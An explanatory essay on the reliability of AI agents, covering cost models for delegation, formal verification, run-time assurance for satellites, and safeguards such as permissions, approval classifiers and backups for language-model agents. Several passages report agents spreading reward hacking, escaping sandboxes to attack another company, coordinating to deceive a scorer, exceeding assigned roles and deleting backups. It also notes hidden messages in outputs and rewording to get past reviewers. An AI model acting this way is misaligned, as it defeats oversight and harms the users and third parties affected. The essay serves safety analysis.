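The possible loss *L* is hard to estimate when the system an agent works on is connected to others. Gordon gives a 1991 example, based on a report in The New York Times. Electricity companies in New York couldn't meet demand, so the telephone company AT&T tried to help by connecting its own generators to the local grid. This caused a local overload, and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network failed, and the failure spread to communications across the country and to other control systems, including air traffic control, and air travel stopped nationwide.

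People made that decision, but Gordon expected software agents to make more of them in future. An agent could have passed any test that covered only its own part of the system, because adding power during a shortage is sensible. The danger came from how the grid and the telephone network depended on each other.

A simple model shows how much this matters. If each failure causes *r* further failures on average, and each of those does the same, the expected total is

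1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + … = 1/(1 − *r*), when *r* is less than 1

If each failure causes an average of *r* = 0.5 further failures, one initial failure leads to an average of two in total. At *r* = 0.9, the total is ten, so if each failure costs the same, the acceptable error rate falls from 1 in 5,800 to 1 in 58,000. When *r* is 1 or more, the expected total has no limit, and failures may continue until little remains that can fail.

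Bad behavior can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see one another's work. Those that rarely cheated when working alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% cheated if the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

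Rejecting a cheat did little to stop other agents from cheating. Of the agents that saw an AI reviewer reject one, 34% still cheated. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% also cheated again on a different problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. A shop that tested its agent alone would learn little about how it behaves in a group.

A similar incident had already happened outside this kind of experiment in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

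### People make mistakes too

One objection is that nobody asks a programmer for 17,500 perfect trials, even though people caused the failure of 1991 and still cause outages. Forlini (2026) reports in *A failure of implementation* that IT staff have been hurrying to repair security flaws that AI discovered, and that some of the repairs have made systems fail. Bainbridge notes that a designer who removes an unreliable operator may replace the operator's errors with the designer's own.

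The objection is right about the calculation, which assumes that the programmer makes no serious errors. If the programmer makes them with probability *h*, delegation pays when

*p* < *h* + $171/*L*

Suppose the programmer would make a million-dollar error once in 1,000 jobs. Because the agent would replace someone who also makes such errors, its acceptable error rate rises from 1 in 5,800 to about 1 in 850, and the number of error-free trials required falls from 17,500 to about 2,600.

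But the shop has to know *h*, and few companies have measured it. A programmer's past work is also better evidence of how they will do the next job than an agent's would be, because people change slowly, while an agent can be replaced overnight with a new version. Errors are also more likely to coincide among agents. A thousand programmers at a thousand shops will rarely make the same mistake on the same day, but a thousand copies of one agent may. Even if the average loss were the same, an insurer or a bank that serves all those shops might survive scattered losses but not simultaneous ones.

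The objection therefore holds for separate, familiar jobs in which the agent and the person make similar mistakes at measured rates, but it is much weaker when many organizations depend on the same agent.

### Most actions can be undone

Another objection is that few of an agent's actions are permanent. Anthropic judged only 0.8% of the actions in its records to be irreversible. Of the incidents collected in Reward Hacking in the Wild, about 79% did no real damage or caused a loss that the user could recover from, 17% took real effort to put right, and 3.4% caused irreversible or critical harm. These incidents come from unverified reports that a language model sorted, and people may be more likely to write about an agent that did something dramatic.

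The shop needs far fewer trials if it can undo an error. If restoring a saved copy limits the loss to $2,000, delegation pays as long as the error rate is below about 1 in 12, and about 35 trials without an error are enough to establish that the rate is that low. Keeping a good backup costs far less than running thousands of trials.

However, a small share of incidents can account for most of the harm. Suppose a minor incident costs $100, a significant one $2,000 and a severe one $50,000. Given the mix of incidents in the collection, the 3.4% that are severe would cause about 82% of the total loss.

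Whether an action is reversible also depends on things outside the agent. PocketOS had backups, but the agent's token allowed it to delete them too. Railway recovered the data, but the rental companies had already lost 30 hours. Other actions, such as sending a confidential document to a stranger, cannot be undone. The objection holds when the agent can't reach the saved copies and someone notices the error before other people act on it.

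### Waiting has a cost

A company that waits for strong evidence goes without the agent's help in the meantime, which is sometimes the greater danger. Suppose criminals are already exploiting a flaw in the shop's checkout page, no programmer is free, and a repair would save the shop $10,000. The shop should then compare the agent's work with doing nothing. With four in five attempts succeeding, the repair is worth $8,000 on average, or $7,915 after subtracting $85 for instructions, the agent and the check. Even if an unnoticed error would cost $1,000,000, delegation is worthwhile at error rates up to about 1 in 126, and about 380 perfect trials would be enough evidence.

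People can also gather evidence about an agent while it does useful work. NASA gave its satellite agent more autonomy in phases, and a company can start an agent on jobs where errors do little harm. This reduces what is lost by waiting to give the agent more responsibility, although success on easy jobs is limited evidence that the agent can do hard ones.

Bainbridge took a stricter view of failures that happen within seconds, such as those in some nuclear reactors. No person can respond in time, so the automatic response must be reliable, whatever the expense. If that is impossible and a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. A calculation of average costs can't replace this rule, because it would justify a small chance of any disaster if the saving were large enough.

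The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. A company that hurries keeps the savings, but much of the loss may fall on its customers, as it did on the rental businesses when PocketOS's database disappeared. A serious accident could also delay other people's use of agents, and Weld and Etzioni warned in 1994 that society would reject agents that weren't safe. The case for going ahead early is therefore strongest when doing nothing is also dangerous and the people who would suffer from a mistake chose to take the risk.

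## Proving that an agent stays within limits, even after it learns

Testing can show that an agent seldom makes a serious mistake, but it takes thousands of trials, and a new version of the agent may need just as many. A proof can cover every case at once, as long as its assumptions hold. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) showed how a planner could guarantee that its own plans were safe. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's science fiction, in which robots must put people's safety ahead of obeying their orders.

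Weld and Etzioni worried about agents that carry out an order in a harmful way. A construction robot told to fill a pothole might repair the road but leave a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot told to bring disk use below 90% might delete irreplaceable files. They asked how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid it without an impractical amount of computation, what the agent should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop people from harming themselves.

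### How a planner protects a file

Their definition of harm uses two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint is a condition that no step of a plan may break. A "restore" constraint is a condition that the agent may break while it works but should re-establish before it finishes.

This constraint protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb: for every file *f*, *f* is on the backup tape or *f* still exists

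Call the condition *C*. Let *W*₀ be the state of the world before the plan starts, and *W*ⱼ its state after action number *j*. A plan of *n* actions satisfies the constraint if, for each file,

*C* is true in *W*₀ ⟹ *C* is true in *W*ⱼ for every *j* from 1 to *n*

The agent is therefore responsible only for new harm. If everyone can already read a private file when the agent starts, the agent doesn't have to hide it. This also means that dont-disturb constraints can never contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

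The planner tests each action before adding it to a plan. For example, it might consider deleting paper.tex to free disk space. Because that file is not on the tape, deleting it would break the constraint, so the planner tries four responses.

| Response | When it works | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The harmful effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file exists |
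| Confront | The action has the harmful effect only in some circumstances, which the planner can prevent | Fails, because the command always deletes the file |
| Evade | The planner can satisfy the constraint in another way | Works if the agent copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner drops the action and looks for another way to free space |

Confronting would work for a command that empties a trash folder. That command deletes paper.tex only if it is in the folder, so the planner could move the file out first.

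If the agent has no tape drive and no other way to free the space, it refuses the user's order, because a dont-disturb constraint outranks the goal. A restore constraint ranks below the goal. Suppose a user wants to find an old message in compressed mail files. The planner first works out how to find the message, then adds steps to compress the files again. It checks that these steps don't make a new mess, and it leaves whatever it can't clean up. This method can miss a tidier plan, because the planner chooses how to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup. Weld and Etzioni expected this to matter little for software, where most actions are easy to reverse.

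Testing an action is quick because the planner only has to compare each of the action's effects with each part of the constraint. Finding a plan that passes may take much longer, and the planner may never find one. Scoring every possible outcome would be more flexible, but an agent might then have to compare every plan to find the best.

They answered the fourth question tentatively. An agent could apply its constraints to people's actions as well as its own, but users would probably find that very annoying, and the agent might spend all its time looking for dangers.

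The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The agent must have all the relevant information about the starting state, nothing else may change the world while it works, and each action must have exactly the effects in its description. The loss of PocketOS's database shows how much the last assumption matters. A single command deleted both the data and the backups. A planner would have rejected that command if the command's description had listed both effects. If the description had omitted the effect on the backups, the planner would have counted them as protection and approved the command.

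### Searching every state for a counterexample

A plan to free disk space ends, but many agents run indefinitely and react to one another. Gordon wanted guarantees for such agents and first replaced Asimov's law with properties precise enough to test, such as "Never delete a user's file."

Model checking tests whether a plan has such a property. The plan must be a finite-state automaton, which has a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The model checker begins at each starting state, follows every move the rules allow, and records the states it reaches. When it finds no new ones, it has covered everything the agent could do under the plan. If the property fails, the checker returns a counterexample, a sequence of actions that breaks it. Gordon mentions a system for protecting buildings from earthquakes in which a model checker found an error that would have made the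 vibrations worse.

Gordon's main example has three agents on another planet. A far rover collects samples and data and delivers them to an intermediary rover, which takes them to a lander. The lander sends the data to Earth. The far rover is always in one of two states, collecting or delivering, and the intermediary is either receiving or delivering. The lander can be transmitting, pausing or receiving. At each step every agent takes an action, observes what the others did and moves to its next state. These are the lander's rules:

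| Lander's state | Next state if the intermediary receives | Next state if the intermediary delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Transmitting | Receiving if the lander transmits; pausing if it pauses | Transmitting |
| Pausing | Receiving | Transmitting |
| Receiving | Transmitting | Receiving |

The property to check is that the intermediary never delivers data to the lander while the lander is transmitting, because the lander would then be receiving new data while sending old data to Earth.

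The checker cannot determine this from any single agent's plan, so it combines the three plans into a joint plan with 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 states, one for each combination of the agents' individual states. The forbidden pair of actions is possible only when the intermediary is in its delivering state and the lander is in its transmitting state. Two of the 12 joint states meet this condition, and the checker must determine whether the agents can ever reach either of them.

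Suppose the far rover starts out collecting, the intermediary receiving and the lander transmitting. In the first step, the far rover delivers, the intermediary receives and the lander transmits. The intermediary then moves to delivering, and the lander's rules move it to receiving at the same moment, so the lander is ready for the delivery. After the delivery, the intermediary goes back to receiving. Gordon's model checker followed all the other paths in the same way and found that the property holds, however long the mission lasts.

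It also confirmed a second property, that whenever the far rover delivers, the lander eventually receives. No single step can violate this property, because the lander could still receive later, so the checker looks for loops. A plan with a limited number of states can run forever only by repeating some of them. The property would fail if, after a delivery, the agents could enter a loop and repeat it forever without the lander receiving anything.

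Checking a joint plan is difficult because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents has *k* states, the joint plan has *k*ⁿ. Gordon's experiments used three agents with 45 states each, which makes 91,125 joint states. Ten such agents would have about 3.4 × 10¹⁶, and a checker that examined a million states a second would need more than 1,000 years to examine them all.

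Researchers have found ways to avoid examining states one at a time, and by 1994 they had checked a system with 10¹²⁰ states. But Gordon notes that many of these methods work only in certain cases and that few are fully automatic.

### Checking again after the agent learns

A proof about a plan no longer applies once the agent changes the plan. Gordon's answer is to repeat the verification after each change. Engineers first verify the plan, repair it if necessary and deploy the agent. When conditions change, the agent makes one small change to its plan and verifies the new version. If the new version fails, the agent chooses a different change or repairs the plan.

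An agent may not have time for a full check, so Gordon looked for changes that are certain to be safe, such as removing an action. If the lander's transmitter breaks, for example, the agent can delete "transmit" from its plan without rechecking the property. Deletion only reduces the set of action sequences the plan allows, so if every original sequence had the property, every remaining one does too. This holds even when the property requires a response to another agent. The agent does need to check that some sequences remain, because a plan that allows none satisfies every property but is useless.

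Adding an action can create sequences the original proof did not cover, so the agent has to check again. Other changes are safe for only some properties.

| Change to a single plan | "Never do X" | "After X, eventually do Y" |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an action or a move, or allow it in fewer circumstances | Safe | Safe |
| Stay in the present state instead of moving to another | Safe | Check again |
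| Replace one move with another that the plan already allows from that state | Safe | Check again |
| Replace a move with a new one to a different state | Check again | Check again |
| Add an action or a move, or allow it in more circumstances | Check again | Check again |

An agent that stays in its current state can't begin doing something forbidden, but it may stay there forever and never give a required response.

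These results apply to one agent, or to several agents that share one joint plan. If each agent changes its own plan separately, only removals are sure to be safe. For example, suppose the lander changes one rule so that, after transmitting while the intermediary receives, it stays in its transmitting state instead of moving to receiving. The change looks harmless in the lander's own plan, but in the first step described above, the intermediary would still move to its delivering state. In the second step, it could deliver while the lander was transmitting, which makes the two steps a counterexample.

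For changes that need another check, Gordon developed methods that check only the affected part of the plan. One was about half a billion times faster than verifying the whole plan again. With three randomly generated plans of 45 states each, the full check took 2,871 seconds (about 48 minutes) on average, and the faster method took six millionths of a second.

That figure applies to one kind of change, allowing an existing move in more circumstances, and one kind of property, "after X, eventually do Y". The full check also did more than the fast one. It searched for every violation and found about 12,500 per run on average, while the fast check only approved or rejected the change. When Gordon tested more general changes with the same kind of property, the best method was about eight times faster than rechecking from scratch.

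At this size, half of the fast check's predictions wrongly rejected a safe change. Because of these mistakes, the agent misses some useful changes, but it doesn't become less safe. It could also try a great many alternatives in the time a full check would take.

In March 2002 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on agents that learn. AAAI's *Safe Learning Agents* includes papers on driver assistance, reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and the alignment of agents' values with their users'. *What Monkeys See and Don't Do* (Bryson and Hauser, 2002) uses agents to model safe learning in primates. Some participants argued that safe agents should learn logical rules, because the results of reinforcement learning were too hard to predict. Others pointed out that users expect an agent to keep solving every problem it could solve before it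 learned. Learning can make an agent worse at its job even if it stays within its safety limits. In one experiment, a successful planner called Blackbox solved far fewer problems after learning as it went along.

### The timing fault in the Remote Agent

Two years before the Remote Agent took control of Deep Space 1, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center checked part of its executive, the program that carried out plans, with a model checker called SPIN. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes what they found and what happened next.

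The executive ran many tasks at once. Each task locked the conditions it depended on, so one task could not turn off a camera while another was using it. The researchers spent 12 person-weeks turning about 3,000 lines of code into a 500-line model. Checking the model took about another week, and each search lasted no more than 20 seconds. They tested whether a task releases its locks before it ends, and whether every task depending on a condition stops if that condition fails.

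The checker led them to five errors. One only made some code run twice. The other four were concurrency errors, which occur when programs running at the same time take their steps in an unexpected order. One of these was in a monitoring program that slept until something changed on the spacecraft:

1. The monitor checks for new changes, finds none and decides to sleep.
2. Before it falls asleep, something changes, and another program sends a signal to wake it. The signal has no effect, because the monitor is still awake.
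3. The monitor goes to sleep and misses the change.

The researchers suggested a way to prevent this, which was to stop other programs from running between the monitor's check and its sleep.

In May 1999 the same kind of error, in a different part of the executive, stopped the agent in space. Two tasks were supposed to wake each other, but one missed its signal and went to sleep, and the other then waited for a signal that only the sleeping task could send. The developers had written this code after the 1997 check. That check was also meant to evaluate the method, and the researchers lacked the resources to verify the whole executive.

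The fault had not appeared in more than 300 hours of tests on JPL's flight software test system. By the rule of three, 300 hours without the fault gives 95% confidence only that it occurs less than once per 100 hours. At a rate of once per 100 hours, a 35-hour flight would still have about a 30% chance of hitting it. The estimate also assumes that the tests resembled the flight, but Havelund and colleagues report that the testers had not anticipated the conditions in which the fault occurred.

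After the failure, the agent's developers gave the Ames researchers the code on a Friday and challenged them to find the error. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and a second group built a model of those lines. By Sunday the model checker had found the error. But the researchers knew that the error involved communication between the planner and the executive, and some of them recognized the pattern from 1997. The weekend therefore showed that a model checker can quickly confirm a suspicion, but it was weaker evidence that the checker would have found the error in the whole program.

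### What a proof leaves out

The 1997 model left out most details of the program, and the researchers did not prove that every error in the program would also appear in the model. All the errors they found in the model turned out to be real errors in the program, but if they had found none, the program could still have contained some.

A model can also be wrong about the world outside the program. In Gordon's model, the rovers and lander always know what the others have done. If a dust storm blocked a message, the lander might transmit when the joint plan required it to receive, and the proof would no longer apply. On NASA's EO-1 satellite, errors in the agent's models were the most common cause of problems in flight. A model checker using those models would have repeated those errors.

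Even with a perfect model, the proven property may not rule out the harm people care about. An agent that never deletes a user's file could still overwrite it with blanks or send it to a stranger. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, argues that rules about actions can't guarantee good outcomes in the physical world, because neither people nor agents can reliably predict the consequences of an action.

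Jilk also proves that no automatic procedure can decide, for every possible agent, whether it will always obey a given set of rules. The proof relies on Rice's theorem (1953) and applies to any rules that forbid something but always leave the agent a permitted action. It doesn't contradict Gordon's results, because plans with a limited number of states are a special case in which the search always ends. It also doesn't rule out proving that a particular agent is safe. But that can take an enormous amount of work, because engineers need a new proof whenever they change the agent's code, and if the agent learns, the proof has to cover everything it might learn from.

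Language models are also hard to check because they have no plan that a checker can read. A model contains billions of numbers instead of states with names like "delivering". Its possible inputs are finite but far too many to search. A model that can distinguish 50,000 pieces of text and reads 1,000 of them at a time has about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ possible inputs.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs remain attractive because some systems need to be more reliable than testing can establish. In the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings*, the engineer George Pappas says machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion. Engineers would need three billion error-free trials to establish that rate by testing.

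*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes a three-part system for getting such assurance for advanced AI. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier looks for a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. The AI's outputs go through the verifier before they can affect the world, so nobody has to understand how the AI produced them.

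The world model doesn't have to be exact to be correct. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defense of the proposal, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, a proof that the agent stays within limits in the model also holds in the real world.

Because of this caution, the verifier blocks more harmless actions when people know less about a situation. Suppose a machine fails at 60 degrees. If the model can put an upper bound of 50 degrees on the temperature, the verifier can prove that the machine is safe. If the lowest bound the model can give is 70, the verifier has to reject the action, even if the machine would really have stayed at 45.

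In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal only moves the problem to the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather have researchers work out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that formal verification deduces results from complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't supply such rules for real situations.

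The reply in defense of this approach is that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and here they are at least written down where people can inspect them. A monitor could also detect when the world departs from the model and switch the AI off. The argument is only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it is certain to succeed or would deal with every risk from AI.

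Critics who commented on the defense were not persuaded. One called the proposal "vaporware." This critic complained that supporters use closed, well-understood systems to argue that it is feasible, but argue that it is important because current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees. Another asked how anyone could build a cautious but correct model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology.

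The examples in the defense do come mostly from well-understood systems. They include aviation, railways and a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The hardest part to simulate was the contact between the ball and the bat's soft rubber, which the developers modeled with three extra springs. The model was accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody had proved a limit on the model's error, so it could not support a guarantee.

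A verified answer might also contain a hidden message, for instance in the AI's choice between two equally good solutions. The defense suggests requiring a proof that the solution is the only correct one. The AI could then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. This could work for some mathematical problems, but a request for a research report or a room for a chess club has many good answers.

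Proof is more practical when engineers can describe the system with equations. A workshop at the 2026 European Control Conference in Reykjavík surveyed learned controllers for robots and other machines, emphasizing methods that have provable guarantees and have worked on real equipment. Such a controller may need to track only a few quantities, like a robot's position and speed, whereas an agent that handles a company's email receives requests that no one can list in advance.

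### Checking a language model's plans and permissions

Engineers can still verify parts of a language-model agent's work. A model could write its plan in a small formal language before acting, and a checker could test the plan as Weld and Etzioni's planner tests its own plans. Suppose the online shop's agent proposes to copy a customer database, convert the copy to a new format and delete the original. The checker could require a proof that a complete copy will exist before the agent deletes the original, regardless of how the model arrived at the plan.

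This has the same problem as the softbot, since somebody has to describe each action and its effects. That is feasible for database commands but not for steps like "negotiate with the supplier", whose effects depend on the supplier's reply. If the agent changes its plan after reading the reply, the checker also has to verify the new plan, as in Gordon's cycle.

An agent's permissions are often easier to check than its plans. In a model of a company's systems, each state could record which access tokens the agent holds and which data still exist, and each permitted command would lead to another state. A model checker could then search for any sequence of commands that would lead to the loss of the main database and its backups. The search would cover every permitted command the agent might try at any time, so the result would not depend on which language model the company used or what that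 model had learned.

For PocketOS, this search would have found a path from the agent's token to the loss of the database if the model included everything the token allowed. If engineers had listed only what they intended the token to do, the search would have missed that path. They would also have to repeat the search whenever someone added a token or changed a permission. And this kind of check can't prevent an agent from misusing the access it needs for its job. An agent that has to send refunds, for example, can still send one to the wrong customer.

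## Safeguards for agents that cannot be proved safe

When an agent is too complicated to prove safe, a simpler program can still check each of its actions before the action takes effect. Engineers call this run-time assurance. The checker only has to test whether an action would break a limit, regardless of why the agent chose it.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Air Force Research Laboratory developed this method for satellites. In the main example, a satellite called the deputy flies around another, the chief, to inspect it. The deputy must see every part of the chief in sunlight without hitting it. In 2005 a spacecraft called DART collided with the satellite it was supposed to meet.

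### From a proposed thrust to a safe one

A neural network steers the deputy. Nobody wrote rules for it to follow. It learned in simulation, through reinforcement learning, which thrusts earned the most reward. The satellite then repeats four steps, up to ten times a second:

1. The network takes in measurements such as the deputy's position and speed, and proposes a thrust.
2. The checker uses the equations of orbital motion to work out what the thrust would do, and compares the result with its limits.
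3. If the thrust keeps within the limits, the checker passes it on unchanged. Otherwise it substitutes a safe one.
4. The thrusters fire, and the sensors measure the new position and speed.

One of the two common ways to find the substitute is to use a switching checker. It predicts the deputy's path and, if the path would break a limit, gives control to a backup program that engineers have already verified. The backup might steer the deputy into an ellipse around the chief that it can follow without using fuel.

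The other kind of checker makes the smallest change that keeps the deputy safe. Engineers write each limit as a quantity *h* that is zero or more while the deputy respects the limit. For a minimum distance of 20 meters, *h* is the distance minus 20. If the network proposes thrust *u*₀, the checker chooses the thrust *u* that

makes ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² as small as possible, while (rate of change of *h*) + α(*h*) ≥ 0 for every limit

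Here α is a function that equals zero when *h* is zero and grows with *h*. This means *h* can fall quickly when the deputy is far from its limits, but only more slowly as the deputy approaches them. At a limit, both *h* and α(*h*) are zero, so *h* can't fall any further. A deputy that starts within its limits therefore stays within them.

Suppose, to simplify, that the network sets the closing speed directly and that α(*h*) is 0.01*h*. The deputy may then approach at up to 1 meter per second when it is 120 meters away and up to 0.5 at 70 meters, but it may not move any closer at 20 meters. If the network proposes 0.8 meters per second, the checker allows that speed at 120 meters and lowers it to 0.5 at 70. Real thrusters change the speed gradually, so a real checker must also leave room to brake.

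### What the proof covers and what the limits miss

This proof covers the checker and the satellite's motion, so it holds for any controller, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. In a laboratory test at Georgia Tech, a person with a joystick acted as the untrusted controller, and a checker kept a sensor from pointing in forbidden directions.

The proof assumes that the measurements and equations are accurate and at least one permitted thrust always exists. Two limits can conflict, for example if the deputy can only point its antenna at Earth by pointing a sensor at the sun. Operators can rank the limits for such cases. A cap on total fuel use doesn't fit the formula, so the project enforced it with a switching checker.

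The project's researchers also tried to prove that a network was safe by itself. With colleagues at Stanford, they proved that one small network would always dock the deputy at a safe speed. But the proof covered only two-dimensional movement, and Hobbs and colleagues accept that current methods work only for small, simple systems.

A checker enforces only the limits it is given. Hobbs and colleagues list eleven limits, including ones on distance, speed, temperature and battery charge, but none on the deputy's exhaust. If exhaust could damage the chief's solar panels, the checker would pass every thrust that did so, and the proof would still be correct.

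Operators can also switch limits off during a mission, which is risky because a network can come to depend on the checker. Networks trained with the checker running and no penalty for its interventions flew into risky situations and relied on the checker to get them out. A small penalty for each intervention during training discourages this.

In the cost model, the checker lowers *p*, the chance of an unnoticed error, for the dangers on its list. It adds little to the cost of running the agent, since most versions took well under two milliseconds per decision on the processors tested. The results come from simulations and from a laboratory where drones imitated satellites, and no satellite has yet flown with the system.

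### Safeguards for language-model agents

A thrust can be described by a few numbers, and "too close" has an exact meaning. A language-model agent might instead send an email or run a command, and whether that does harm depends on who receives the email or what else the command affects. People who use these agents therefore combine several safeguards, none of which has a comparable proof. In the table, *q* is the chance that the agent's work fails the check, and *L* is the harm from an unnoticed error.

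| Safeguard | What it lowers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | *L*, because the agent can reach less | Setup time for each new tool or website |
| Isolated test environment | *L*, because mistakes damage only a copy | Building the copy and keeping it up to date |
| Approval before an action | *p*, if the approver spots the mistake | The approver's time, and a wait for the agent |
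| Backups and undo | *L*, because people can reverse the damage | Storage, and time spent restoring |
| Logs | *p* and *L*, if someone finds the error early | Time spent reading them |
| Stopping to ask | *q* and *p*, because the agent guesses less | A wait for the answer |

### Permissions and isolation

At OpenAI, Codex can write only in certain folders and connect only to expected websites, and it needs approval to visit an unfamiliar one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of isolation, or sandboxing, as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. If an online shop adds five permissions a month, and each takes 20 minutes to configure at $80 an hour, the work costs about $133, or about $7 per job when spread over 20 jobs.

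Permissions fail when they allow more than anyone intended, as the PocketOS token did, or when they exist only as instructions. In *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three language-model agents build the control program for a small laboratory sorting line with a robot arm. The instructions assigned all robot work to one agent, but the agent in charge of the whole line used the robot agent's software to write the arm's motion code itself. It delegated the work only after an explicit reminder. An enforced permission would have denied it access to that software.

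Isolation can fail through a service that agents need for their work. When OpenAI's agents broke out and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, they used an internal service that supplied software packages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that the agents left files for one another on this service and reached the internet through it.

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its agents, but another one got out on 20 September. It exploited a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October.

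OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, down from two and a half hours, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. A stop button helps when harm builds up over minutes or hours, but preventing faster harm requires withholding the access the agent would need to cause it.

An isolated copy can also be used for rehearsal, as JPL did when it tested the drives that Claude planned on a simulated rover. A rehearsal can miss any fault that depends on a difference between the copy and the real system. The test equipment for the EO-1 satellite, for example, lacked a transceiver.

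### People approve almost everything

A person who approves each of an agent's actions can stop a mistake before it happens. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, since most requests are harmless.

Hyrax, a software website, reports that testers in Anthropic's study blocked a dangerous command in only 143 of 1,053 chances, or 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Bainbridge's monitoring problem thus affects people who must respond to each request as well as people who only watch.

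Anthropic's alternative is a classifier, a program that allows or blocks each action. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as sessions went on. Suppose an agent attempts a dangerous command in one job out of 1,000. Such a command would get through about once in 1,160 jobs at the testers' blocking rate, and about once in 9,100 at the classifier's. If each command that got through cost the online shop $1,000,000, only the classifier would meet the shop's limit of one in 5,800 jobs.

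Anthropic ran this comparison on its own product, and testers may be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. But a gap this large would probably remain even if the testers had been much more careful. The classifier is now the default on several of Anthropic's plans, though large companies on its Enterprise plan still have to choose it.

OpenAI offers something similar for Codex. *Auto-review* explains that the main agent works inside its sandbox and requests approval to do anything outside it. A separate agent then decides based on what the user wanted and what harm the action might do. OpenAI keeps the two roles apart because it optimizes the main agent to finish the task. According to OpenAI, sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and the reviewing agent approves about 99% of requests. After a rejection, Codex often finds a safer way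 to continue.

*The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) cites OpenAI's figure that its reviewer catches 99.3% of dangerous actions. This doesn't show that the reviewer is better than Anthropic's classifier, because the two companies used different tests. Neither test covers attackers who keep rewording a request until the reviewer or classifier accepts it.

An automatic reviewer can also lack information that a person would have. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or if it has too little information about the system. For example, it may allow a command to delete an old copy of some data if it has no information showing that this is the only copy. The classifier also sometimes blocks harmless actions, which raises the cost of finishing the job.

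Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Business customers who adopted the classifier also completed about 25% more pull requests, though this may be partly because the keenest users adopted it first.

People seem to pay more attention to plans than to individual actions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its requests to take an action. Some of those plans were probably not what the user wanted, but the difference suggests that users read them. A company could have people approve the plan and any irreversible action, and leave the rest to a classifier. If an agent takes 500 actions and each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all of them takes more than four hours. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's records, only four would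 need a person's approval, which would take two minutes. But someone has to identify those four correctly, and an action like deleting a backup may look reversible until the company needs the backup.

### Undo, records and questions

Backups limit the harm only if the shop makes them often and keeps them long enough to discover the error. A shop that copies its database every night can lose up to a day's orders. If it deletes each copy after a week and takes ten days to discover that an agent corrupted its prices, every remaining copy contains the error.

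Actions are harder to undo when an agent controls machines. Liu and colleagues point out that a robot arm may already have moved when the confirmation of a command gets lost. An agent that tries again could make it move twice. Before retrying, the agent must compare its record of commands with the arm's actual position. An agent issuing a refund needs a similar check, because the shop might pay twice if the bank's reply went missing.

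Logs help people find an error and trace its cause, but they contain only what someone chose to record. In the sorting trials, one version of the control program kept reading its sensors while the robot moved, and a later version waited for the robot to finish. The records show this change but not the reason for it, so an engineer can't tell from them whether it is safe to change back. Similarly, OpenAI finds a model easier to monitor if it writes down an intention to cheat, but a model may cheat without doing so.

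No person can read everything, so OpenAI uses software to monitor its most capable models and has people investigate the alarms. This reduces how much people have to read, but checking a log the next month is too late to stop anything. Even when someone reads it soon enough, people still have to respond quickly, as the delay in September showed.

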